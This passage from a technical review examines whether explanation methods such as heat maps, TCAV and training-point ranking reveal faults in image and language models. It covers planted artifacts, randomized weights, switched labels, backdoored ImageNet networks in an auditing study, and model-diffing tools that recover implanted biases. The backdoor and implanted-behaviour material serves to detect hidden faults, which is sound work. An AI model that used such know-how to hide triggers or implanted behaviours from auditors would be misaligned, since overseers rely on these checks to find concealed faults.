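The tag and the blur differ in their masks as well as their visibility. The tag's mask is black except for a small area, while the blur's mask is bright across the background, like the strict mask in the bird-and-dog study. A mostly dark heat map resembles the tag's mask much more, whatever it highlights. This probably explains part of the gap in scores, and scoring a completely black map against both masks would show how much. It is also unclear what a correct map of the blur looks like. A network could recognise the blur by the contrast between a sharp hand and a soft background, so a map that highlights the hand's outline could be correct.

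The numbers for blur are also uncertain. An appendix table for the bone-age networks lists scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison with the mask, under a different name.

Zhou and colleagues varied only the artifact's visibility. They again assigned labels at random and trained 100 networks, 20 for each of their five artifacts. Within each group of five networks, the artifact covered the same region but had a different strength in each network. For example, the watermark's font size ranged from 7 to 15 pixels, and noise replaced between 2% and 10% of the pixels in the vertical stripe. As before, the share of attribution inside the region should be close to 100% at every strength.

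SHAP's share for the watermark rose steadily with the font size, so SHAP was least useful for the watermarks a person would be most likely to miss. The other combinations of method and artifact showed no consistent trend with visibility. Adebayo and colleagues cite this work as evidence that attribution methods are ineffective for non-visible artifacts, but the maps were unreliable for visible artifacts as well.

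*Feature salience* includes an experiment with an artifact that has no location. Half of the animal pictures were darker than normal, and half of the vehicle pictures were lighter. The networks learned this shortcut, and their area under the ROC curve fell from 0.97 on similar pictures to 0.64 when brightness no longer depended on the class. Because the researchers encoded each picture as hue, lightness and saturation, they could measure how much of the attribution went to lightness.

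With four of the five methods, the share given to lightness depended on how bright the test picture was, and was about the same whether or not the network relied on brightness. The exception was deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation. As a user would want, it gave lightness a larger share for altered pictures than for normal ones only in the networks that had learned the shortcut. A user would still have to suspect lightness first, since ordinary heat maps don't separate it from colour.

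### False alarms

Two columns of the table above, known signal and false alarm against the mask, show how strongly a highlighted tag suggests that the network relies on it. Both compare the map of a tagged image with the tag's position, and they differ only in whether the network relies on the tag. The spurious networks, which rely on the tag, scored 0.09 to 0.21 higher than the normal ones in the bone-age task and 0.01 to 0.13 higher for knees. For dogs they scored at most 0.07 higher, and with the plain gradient they scored lower, at 0.71 compared with 0.76.

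Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods attribute importance to the tag even when the model doesn't use it. The dark-map problem applies here too, since a map can resemble the tag's mask without highlighting the tag. But this problem affects the comparison between the two columns less, and that comparison suggests that the tag's brightness does little to distinguish a faulty network from a sound one.

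The watermark experiment in *Feature salience* provides stronger evidence, using average attribution instead of SSIM. The researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the confounded condition, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced condition, half of each did, so the watermark didn't help distinguish them. In the third, no training image had a watermark. The confounded networks used the watermark, and their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on balanced test images.

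The researchers then drew heat maps of the same test images with and without the watermark. Without it, the watermark's area received about as much attribution per pixel as the rest of the image. With it, the area received about twice as much in all three conditions. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method, while the network's training condition, confounded or balanced, explained 2% to 3%. The ratio was highest for networks trained on images without watermarks.

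An edge detector, which has no access to the network, also responded strongly to the watermark. When the researchers recoded the images' colours so that bright pixels had small values instead of large ones, three of the five methods mostly gave the watermark less weight, although the pictures and the networks' accuracy had not changed.

The comparison has limits. These networks learned mostly from the animals and only partly from the watermark, so a large difference between conditions was unlikely. Networks in the balanced condition may also process the watermark to ignore it, which some would count as influence. Still, all five methods gave the watermark slightly more weight in the confounded networks, and the difference was statistically very clear. The maps did reflect the fault, but far too weakly for someone to notice it in a single map.

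### What a low similarity score means

The 2022 study's central claim, that heat maps don't reveal an unknown signal, is based on the cause-for-concern measure. A high score on this measure means the maps give no warning. Guided backpropagation fits the claim, with tag scores between 0.64 and 0.75 across the three tasks, which is unsurprising given its results in Yang and Kim's study.

The other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the scale that Adebayo and colleagues use. The methods' maps of ordinary, untagged images looked quite different depending on whether the network had learned the tag. Taken at face value, this counts against the claim, and the blur results count against it more strongly, because the same three methods had even lower cause-for-concern scores there, between 0.22 and 0.38.

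Adebayo and colleagues also note that the false-alarm scores are typically higher than the cause-for-concern scores, and infer that the methods are more prone to false alarms than to useful warnings. This seems to read the cause-for-concern score backwards, since a lower score means a larger difference between the maps and so more opportunity for a warning.

The face-value reading is not safe either. Two networks that start from different random weights can learn the same task in different ways, and their heat maps may differ even if neither has a fault. The missing quantity is the similarity between two normal networks $f_n$ and $f_n'$ with different seeds. The effect of the fault is then

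$$\Delta=S\bigl(E(f_n,x_n),E(f_n',x_n)\bigr)-S\bigl(E(f_s,x_n),E(f_n,x_n)\bigr)$$

If two normal networks have a similarity of 0.37, then $\Delta$ is zero for the gradient in the bone-age task, and the score shows no effect of the fault beyond the usual variation between networks. If their similarity is 0.80, the fault has changed the maps a great deal. The published scores are compatible with both possibilities. Comparing the ten pairs among the five normal networks would have settled this, but the tables do not include that comparison.

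Work on other medical images suggests that maps can vary widely between sound networks. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compares networks that diagnose glaucoma from photographs of the retina. Maps from networks trained on different portions of the data had a median correlation of roughly 0 to 0.25 for two of the four architectures, and higher for the other two. In *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*, researchers trained chest X-ray networks five times, changing only the random starting weights. The overlap between the brightest areas of the maps and the areas experts had marked varied substantially from run to run.

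These results use different measures, so they can't be subtracted from the scores for the tag, but they make it plausible that much of the low similarity comes from the seeds. The claim that the maps give no warning may still be correct, but the cause-for-concern scores don't establish it.

Even a large $\Delta$ would help the engineer only indirectly. She has one network and no normal version to compare it with, so she has to recognize that a map looks wrong on its own. The study's experiment with people gives better evidence on this point. Participants who had not heard about possible artifacts did not reliably reject the faulty models with any of the explanation methods.

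### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues applied the same three comparisons to TCAV. For the bone-age task, they used six regions marked by a radiologist as the ordinary concepts. Doctors inspect these regions, which include the wrist and particular finger joints. When the researchers added the tag or the stripe to the concepts, TCAV showed that the spurious networks were sensitive to it, but TCAV did not show sensitivity to the blur. It found no sensitivity to the planted signals in normal networks, so it was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps.

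When the list contained only anatomical concepts, the scores of spurious and normal networks did not differ significantly for any of the three signals. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test used here checks whether two sets of values could come from the same distribution. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, particularly with few concepts. But the result fits how the method works, because the score for a wrist concept need not change when the network also learns to read a tag.

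Automatic concept discovery could remove the need to guess the artifact. One such method, ACE, cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. It can find a tag only if the tag gets its own segment, which happened in 25% of the examples that Adebayo and colleagues tried. The segmentation was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

Much as the engineer's problem suggests, the spurious network's most influential training images contained the signal more often when the test image had it, but training-point ranking gave no significant indication of a fault when the test image lacked it.

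The study also recorded what fraction of the top training images belong to the same class as the test image, which other researchers had proposed as a sign of a good explanation. This fraction went up in the spurious networks. When a network groups images by their tag, the top training images for a tagged test image will be other tagged images, which all belong to one class in this experiment. A user who relied on this measure would trust the faulty network more.

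### Information that a person cannot see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* is a direct reply to the 2022 study. Its title goes on to claim that some explanations *may* be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. The researchers replace the person with a classifier that receives an explanation and has to decide whether it came from a faulty or a normal network. The procedure is as follows:

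1. Train 100 networks with the artifact and 100 without it, all from different starting weights.
2. Generate explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train the classifier on them.
3. Generate explanations from the remaining 60 networks, using images that the classifier has not seen.
4. Report the classifier's accuracy on these as the divergence score, where 0.5 is guessing.

The name comes from information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average loss $\ell$, measured in bits, is

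$$\ell=1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\text{faulty}},\,P_{\text{normal}})$$

$D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. It is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. Real classifiers were rarely good enough for the equation to hold, so the researchers used accuracy instead.

This design deals with the problem of random seeds. The classifier has to recognise faulty networks it was not trained on, so differences between individual networks don't help it. The score also means the same thing for every type of explanation, whereas the 2022 measures use SSIM for heat maps and significance tests for the rest.

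The researchers demonstrated both kinds of score on artificial heat maps. The cause-for-concern score was 0.991 for ideal maps and 0.996 for pure noise, so it could not separate them. The divergence scores were 0.823 for ideal maps and 0.512 for noise. The cause-for-concern score failed partly because of how they computed SSIM. Adebayo and colleagues found that two images of random noise scored close to 0, but here such pairs score close to 1, possibly because the maps had very small pixel values. With such values, the two constants in the SSIM formula dominate and push the result towards 1.

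The main experiments used two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, with a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image as the artifact. These are the scores for Integrated Gradients, a training-point method, and a method that reads concepts out of the network's activations:

| Explanation | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
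|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Training examples | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Concepts | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Every score is above 0.5. The heat maps were informative even for images that had no artifact and belonged to a class unconnected with the artifact. On those images the classifier was right 59% to 69% of the time with dSprites, and at least 98% of the time with 3dshapes. The researchers could not see any sign of the fault in these 3dshapes maps.

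The ideal heat map for such an image marks only the shape, whichever network it comes from, and the classifier did no better than chance (0.49) when given ideal maps. With real maps it was almost perfect on 3dshapes, so it must have relied on traces that a correct explanation would not contain. Training on altered images probably changes a network in many small ways, some of which show up in the maps. A harmless change in the training data might do the same. One could test this by giving the classifier maps from two groups of networks that differ in something unrelated to any fault.

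The classifier also had help that the engineer lacks. It learned from 140 networks already labeled as faulty or not, and the faulty ones all had the artifact it later had to detect. The artifact is "unknown" only in the sense that nobody told the classifier where to look. A fairer test of discovery would train it on some artifacts and test it on others. Because the classifier only outputs yes or no, an engineer who learns that her network has a fault still has to find out what the fault is.

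So the two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. The 2022 study tests whether someone inspecting a few explanations would become suspicious, while the reply measures whether any statistical difference exists. In the cat-and-dog experiment, too, the watermark's role in training made a highly significant difference that nobody could see by looking at a map. The researchers behind the divergence scores similarly recommend work on ways to extract the hidden information.

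### Searching for candidates

Several newer methods look for patterns across many explanations, so the user no longer has to pick the right input. SpRAy, an early example, clusters heat maps in the hope of grouping images for which the network uses the same shortcut. Delzer and Bender used it to sort images into groups, because many techniques for repairing a model require knowing which training images contain the artifact. They made the artifact so predictive that few images broke the pattern. SpRAy performed poorly under these conditions and with complex features, but they know of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling by hand.

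Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, put the candidates into words. They cut out the sound segments that explain a classifier's decisions and have several audio-language models caption them. A language model then extracts recurring concepts, and a person reviews the list. On datasets they built with and without spurious correlations, the procedure reliably revealed learned shortcuts, such as a classifier that used laughter to recognise applause. Laughter is easy to name, but a faint hum from one recording device might never appear in a caption, so this approach may have the same difficulty with faint artifacts as a human listener.

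For text, *UNMASK* (2026) checks candidate cues against the training data before running more expensive tests. Suppose that exclamation marks might make a classifier call a review positive. The relevant reviews are negative ones with exclamation marks, where the cue and the correct label disagree. If $b(x)=1$ means that the cue is present, $y$ is the correct label, $\hat y$ the prediction and $y_k$ the label that the cue suggests, the rate of interest is

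$$r_{\text{present}}=P(\hat y=y_k \mid b(x)=1,\; y\neq y_k)$$

A cue passes if this rate is significantly higher than the rate for texts without the cue. Cues that pass are then tested with altered texts. The check takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to interpret a heat map, but it needs examples that contradict the cue. Many planted-artifact experiments have no such examples because every text with the cue has the same label.

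*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) studies vision models whose shortcuts are unknown and may vary from image to image. It summarises where in the image the model relies on shortcuts, then tests whether intervening on those regions changes the model's performance.

*ShortcutProbe* (2025) largely avoids the need for a person to recognise the artifact. It searches a trained model for features that make the model overconfident in a class and don't generalise, then retrains the model so that these features lead to large errors. It needs no labels for the artifact, and nobody has to look at an explanation. An engineer could use it to repair the knee network without learning that the fault was a hospital tag, but she wouldn't know to check the hospital's other models for the same fault.

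## Models made to differ from a normal one

The engineer with the knee X-rays had only one network. In other experiments, researchers make two or more models that differ in a known way, then check whether the explanations differ too.

### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Ribeiro and colleagues ran such an experiment with a classifier that sorted product reviews into positive and negative. They used 2,000 reviews of books and 2,000 of DVDs, and added ten meaningless artificial features to each dataset. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% of those in the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both, so a classifier that relied on it would do worse there.

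They then trained pairs of random forests, each a set of 30 decision trees that vote, until the two forests' validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but their test accuracies differed by at least 5%. The validation set had only 320 reviews, so both forests must have got the same number right.

A program simulating the user received explanations of a few validation reviews and marked every artificial feature in them as untrustworthy. It then counted the validation predictions it should distrust because of the marked features, and chose the forest with fewer of these predictions. Over 800 runs, LIME led to the better forest more often than a greedy method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. A gradient-based method did only slightly better than guessing.

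The choice of reviews mattered too. Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight of feature $j$ in the explanation of review $i$. Ribeiro and colleagues' selection procedure, submodular pick, looks for a small set $V$ of reviews with a high coverage

$$c(V)=\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\exists\, i\in V: W_{ij}>0\bigr]\,I_j,\qquad I_j=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

It adds one review at a time, always the one that raises $c$ most, so the user sees many important features and few repetitions. With LIME, this worked much better than random selection when the user saw only a few reviews.

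Choosing between the two forests is hard because their validation accuracy doesn't show which is worse. The artificial features are also weak predictors. If the classes are equally common, a review with one of these features belongs to the favoured class only two-thirds of the time, whereas the hospital tag in the previous section appeared in a single class. Both forests could have learned the features, so the user has to judge how much each forest relies on them.

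The test is artificial in how much information the simulated user has. The program identifies every meaningless feature as soon as it appears in an explanation, while a person would have to work out which words are suspicious. The program also starts with the information that one forest is worse.

Ribeiro and colleagues then asked people recruited online, who had basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning, to choose between two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The original classifier had learned from the full posts, including headers and the names of frequent posters. The other had learned from the posts after the researchers removed many of these features by hand. The original classifier was more accurate on newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about the same subjects (57.3% against 69.0%), so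 anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

In each condition, 100 participants saw six documents, each with up to six highlighted words per classifier. They were good at choosing the cleaned classifier with either explanation method, and best with LIME and submodular pick. No group chose between the classifiers without explanations, so the study doesn't measure how much the explanations helped. The comparison also depended on a cleaned classifier, which existed only because the researchers already knew what was wrong with the data.

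### Scrambled weights

A simpler way to make a model differ is to replace its trained weights with random values. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and compared the network's heat maps before and after. For a linear model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so new weights give a new explanation. If a map stays the same when the weights change completely, it can't contain much information about what the network learned.

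"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights of trained networks both cumulatively, from the output layer down to the input, and one layer at a time. The largest network was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet and randomized in 17 blocks. The saliency maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same throughout.

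The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the measure. The outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomized several blocks of the model, and the rank correlation with the original map remained substantial when they ignored the signs of the scores. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The method multiplies the gradients by the input, so the input image remains visible in the map even if the gradients are noisy. A user who sees the map without signs could easily think it came from a normal model.

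In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues applied the same procedure to VGG-16, another ImageNet network, to test whether explanations reveal accidentally reset weights. Randomizing the upper layers did not change the explanations from guided backpropagation, deconvolution, Deep Taylor, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). These methods all pass scores back through the network using modified rules that add up positive contributions.

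*When Explanations Lie* (2019) traces the problem to the modified rules. Roughly, each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix $A_l$ without negative entries. The product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector $c$:

$$A_1A_2\cdots A_L\,r\;\approx\;c\,(\gamma^{\top}r)$$

Here $r$ contains the scores at the output, and $\gamma^{\top}r$ is a single number. The upper layers can therefore change the brightness of the whole map but have little effect on its pattern, and the usual rescaling of heat maps removes the difference in brightness.

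*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes another explanation, that these maps represent the input information the network uses and do not score the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists guided backpropagation as the example of a method that fails this check.

However, scrambling a network's weights is a weak bug test. Idahl and colleagues point out that such a network predicts wrongly, so monitoring its loss and the standard performance metrics is enough to detect the bug. Participants in the 2020 study also rejected such a network because of its predictions, and rarely because of its heat maps. The procedure makes more sense as a minimum requirement for explanation methods, which is how the 2018 study presents it.

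Even as a minimum requirement, this test is disputed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the task. An image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, contains only the digit. A random network may already respond to the digit's outline, which a correct map of the trained network should also show. In that case, similar maps from the two networks are not evidence against the method.

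They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from that of a random network. In one task, each image shows a digit, either alone or with a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the added shape and another the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both marked the relevant object in each case. The same happened with pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. The argument rests largely on example maps, and it is hard to reconcile with Yang and Kim's finding that guided backpropagation outlined a dog whether or not the network relied on it.

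Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the check rewards change. If two maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero, and the second factor of the SSIM formula shrinks to

$$\frac{c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

This is close to zero for maps that vary a lot, so a method that draws random dots gets an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps explain why the plain gradient does so well.

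Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomized. The network can be written as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower part and $g$ is the upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a patch of lake or grass, no $g$ can, so a correct map leaves the patch dark before and after randomization. This argument doesn't apply to a completely random network, which has no intact part. In a separate test, they covered parts of the picture and measured the effect on the prediction. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient.

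In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the check to sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a language model's internal activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. They trained the autoencoders on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Another language model then described each feature in words, and they scored each description by whether a language model could use it to recognise the words that activate the feature.

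In many settings, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models, particularly at the larger sizes. When the researchers replaced the representation of every word with fresh noise, the score dropped to about chance, so it does have some meaning. The score seems to be high for features that respond to a single word, which even a random network can have. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words only in the trained models.

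### Wrong labels

In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues also made a network differ from a normal one by switching the labels of 10% of the training images in their bird-and-dog dataset. They then compared heat maps of the same image from a network trained on it with the correct label and a network trained on it with the wrong label. The similarity (SSIM) between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods they tested. They concluded that the maps might be ineffective for identifying mislabelled examples.

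This is probably right for someone who inspects maps one by one, but it doesn't mean the maps are wrong. A network may fail to learn a wrong label and still classify the bird correctly. The faulty network had a training accuracy of 93.2%. If this figure counts the switched labels as correct, the network must have learned at least 32% of them, but it may not have learned the rest. Even when it learned to label a bird as a dog, it may still have used the part of the image that shows the bird. A heat map shows where the evidence is, and the fault here is in the label the network assigns based on that evidence.

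Training-point ranking is a more natural choice for this bug because it points to the examples themselves. Idahl and colleagues recount that Koh and Liang switched 10% of a dataset's labels to show that influence functions can help find the switched ones.

### Twelve normal networks and 24 anomalous ones

Like the cause-for-concern scores, these similarities lack a comparison between normal networks. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, provide one by training 12 normal reference networks. All are ResNet-50 image classifiers trained on ImageNet with the same settings, and only the random seed differs. The researchers compare them with 24 anomalous networks of the same design, in seven families:

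- Three learned from photographs with added noise, a technique called randomised smoothing.
- Six went through adversarial training, on photographs altered to cause mistakes.
- One learned from photographs with artificial textures, which makes it more sensitive to shape.
- Six have a backdoor, an implanted association between a trigger pattern and a wrong label.
- Four learned from photographs of which 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% had the number of the class printed in the corner.
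- Three never saw one of the 1,000 classes: backpack, academic gown or Welsh springer spaniel.
- One learned from photographs with blurred faces.

Denain and Steinhardt call the noise, adversarial and texture families stark, because they usually lower validation accuracy noticeably. The texture network reached 60%, and the noise networks at most 40%. The other anomalies are subtle. The backdoors, for example, lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The main exception is the network trained with a class number on every image, which also lost a lot of accuracy.

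The anomaly score compares the explanation $z$ of a suspect network with the explanations $z_1,\dots,z_n$ of the reference networks for the same image:

$$A=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(z,z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i,z_j)}$$

The distance $d$ is LPIPS, which uses the features of a separate image network and agrees well with human judgements of similarity. The numerator is the average distance from the suspect to the references, and the denominator is the average distance among the references.

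Suppose three reference networks have pairwise distances of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, which average 0.25. If the suspect's distances to the three are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, which average 0.35, its score is $0.35/0.25=1.4$. A score near 1 would mean that the suspect differs from normal networks about as much as they differ from each other.

For detection, Denain and Steinhardt average the score over 50 random ImageNet images. A method detects the anomaly if the suspect's average is higher than every reference network's. In the example, the references score 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 if each one's distance to itself is left out, so a suspect would be detected at 1.4 but not at 1.05.

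They tested four attribution methods and Caricatures, a form of feature visualisation. A Caricature is a synthetic image that drives a layer's activations in the same direction as the original picture does. The table gives the number of anomalous networks that each method detected:

| Method | Stark (of 10) | Backdoor (of 6) | Class number (of 4) | Missing class (of 3) | Blurred faces (of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
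| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The methods detected anomalies most reliably in networks whose validation accuracy had already fallen, so a developer would have noticed most of these faults without an explanation method. Three methods missed one stark anomaly, in the network that had received the weakest adversarial training. No method detected more than half of the 14 subtle anomalies, and none detected a missing class or the blurred faces.

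Some of these results are fragile. An isolated success means little, because a thirteenth normal network would have the highest score by chance about one time in 13. When the distance was computed with a different image network, guided backpropagation found one of the three missing classes, and the number of backdoors it found changed from four to one or five. Some of the stark networks also came from other research groups and had different training settings, such as batch size, which may have helped raise their scores.

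Denain and Steinhardt say they made the tests easy, so that a failure is strong evidence against a method but a success is only weak evidence for it. The reference networks are unusually alike, and half of the backdoors involved 30% to 50% of the training images. But the choice of images makes detection harder than this suggests. Only about one in 20 random sets of 50 images would contain a backpack, so the explanations must differ on images unrelated to the fault.

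Their localisation test removes this difficulty. It uses 40 normal images and 40 on which the network behaves abnormally, such as photographs with a trigger or from the missing class. For the blurred-face network, the abnormal images are harmonica photographs with faces, since harmonica was the class that lost the most accuracy. A method does well if the anomaly score is higher for the abnormal images. The result is an area under the ROC curve, here in per cent, and anything between 40 and 60 is compatible with guessing:

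| Method | Backdoor | Class number | Missing class | Blurred faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 100 | 69–80 | 43–69 | 87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 94–99 | 42–85 | 46–61 | 85 |
| Grad-CAM | 95–99 | 53–55 | 58–81 | 76 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 96–100 | 51–70 | 40–74 | 79 |
| Caricatures (seven layers) | 37–93 | 39–77 | 32–67 | 28–82 |

The attribution methods were nearly perfect on backdoors, but across all methods and anomalies, 54% of the scores were between 40% and 60%. Caricatures had detected every backdoored network from ordinary images, yet at most layers they responded little to the trigger. Integrated Gradients had detected only one of the six networks but reliably singled out the images with triggers. A method can therefore look excellent or nearly useless on the same fault, depending on which images it is given.

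The same pattern held for the network trained on blurred faces. All four attribution methods failed to detect it at first, but they did fairly well when given images of harmonica players. When a class was left out of training, images of that class hardly helped. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that leaving out a class has little effect on the features a network learns, because most features are used for several classes.

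The researchers were surprised that localisation didn't improve when more training images had a class number. For Integrated Gradients, it fell from 85% to 42% when the share of numbered images rose from half to all. This is probably because the network in the second case was never trained on a photograph without a number, so the images that the test treats as normal were the ones outside its training distribution.

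### Comparing models in newer work

The method needs a set of normal networks, and Denain and Steinhardt concede that a developer with a large new model may not have such a set. Recent work often compares a model with a changed version of it or with a competitor, which developers can do in practice.

For vision models, *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) presents a method for visualising how two networks represent the same images differently. The researchers first tested it on models with known conceptual differences, and report that it recovered these where existing explanation methods failed. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compares two networks by the concepts they use and checks whether a difference in concepts affects their decisions. This check matters because two sound networks can represent the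 same thing in different ways, as variation between random seeds suggests.

With language models, researchers usually compare a fine-tuned model with the original, a method called model diffing. One tool for this is the crosscoder, which learns a shared dictionary of features for both models. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier crosscoders struggled when fine-tuning changed only a narrow part of the behaviour, a problem similar to the one with subtle anomalies. Their version favours features that change between the two models. On ten models trained to have a known peculiarity, such as belief in a false fact, it reliably found features that caused the behaviour. It did better than methods based on sparse autoencoders but only matched methods that don't use autoencoders of this kind.

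These models may be easy cases, because a fault that arose during broad training might leave a fainter trace than those reported in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). *Diff Mining* (2026) needs only the models' output scores for each possible next word, and looks for words that fine-tuning has made more likely, even in unrelated text. It found more than a third of the biases that researchers had implanted, without prior information about them, but missed the rest even though the original model was available for comparison.

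False alarms are a problem here too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a feature, found only in the fine-tuned model, for confessing past faults. The model may not use this feature, and the original may have an equivalent that the tool missed. Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction that represents a feature, and dictionary methods can't yet distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. In a much simpler approach the review describes, a language model reads many pairs of answers from the two models and summarises how they differ. This approach did as well on many dimensions as a method based on sparse autoencoders, without access to the models' internals.

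## Inputs unlike the training data

A network can also fail when its weights and training data are sound but it receives an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike its training data. Somebody might give a digit reader a picture of a shoe, or a hospital might change the settings of its X-ray machine. Adebayo and colleagues call this test-time contamination. Many tests of explanation methods cover part of an input to see whether that part mattered, which may also make the input out-of-distribution.

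### Clothes for a digit reader

In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues used pictures from Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of clothes. They gave these pictures to four networks. Three had the design of their bird-and-dog network, and had learned from clothes, from handwritten digits, and from birds and dogs. The fourth was a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. For each picture, they compared the heat map from the clothes network with the map from each of the other three, using SSIM and the rank correlation. These are the averages over 190 pictures for five of the 15 methods:

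| Method | SSIM: digits | SSIM: birds and dogs | SSIM: ImageNet | Rank: digits | Rank: birds and dogs | Rank: ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

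Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps look alike but rank the pixels quite differently, so debugging by eye can mislead. This fits the results for the gradient and Integrated Gradients, but it fits guided backpropagation less well, because that method's pixel rankings for the digit and clothes networks were clearly related. They also single out the ImageNet network's maps as visually similar, although that network had the lowest SSIM for 12 of the 15 methods.

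A network trained on digits can produce a map that traces the outline of a shirt, because the outline comes from the picture. A user who sees this map could wrongly conclude that the network recognises shirts. The black background of these pictures probably adds to the effect, because methods that multiply by the input leave it dark in every map.

Like the cause-for-concern scores, these numbers lack a comparison between two clothes networks with different random seeds. If those two networks' gradient maps also had a rank correlation of zero, the zeros in the table would not be due to the inputs being unlike the training data.

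In practice, someone who has a digit reader and a picture of a shirt, like the engineer with the knee X-rays, has no second network for comparison. She can compare the shirt's map with the same network's maps of ordinary digits and hope to notice something odd, but the experiment doesn't test this comparison.

A user can also notice an unfamiliar input without an explanation method, by looking at the prediction. A digit classifier can only answer with a digit, so anyone who sees a shirt labelled "7" can tell that something went wrong without a heat map. When a dog-breed classifier was given unfamiliar breeds, participants in the same study rejected it because its labels were wrong. Another option is to check the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its top class. This requires no extra computation and can be done automatically, but it is unreliable. The network divides all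 the probability among the classes it knows, so it can be confident even when the input belongs to none of them. Dedicated out-of-distribution detectors instead score how far an input, or the network's internal response to it, lies from the training data, and flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

Adebayo and colleagues compare heat maps only with other heat maps, so it is unclear whether a map adds anything to these checks. It seems most likely to help when the prediction is plausible, as with an X-ray that went through the wrong pre-processing. Clothes in a digit reader are about as far from that case as possible. (A backdoor trigger is an unusual input too, but one that the network has learned to respond to.)

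### Deletion tests

The usual way to score an explanation without a planted artifact is to remove the parts of the input it ranks highest and see how the output changes. There are many variants, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that they are not equivalent. Two common ones for text use the model's confidence $f(x)_{\hat y}$ in its original prediction $\hat y$:

$$\mathrm{Comp}=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x_{\text{without top }k})_{\hat y},\qquad \mathrm{Suff}=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x_{\text{only top }k})_{\hat y}$$

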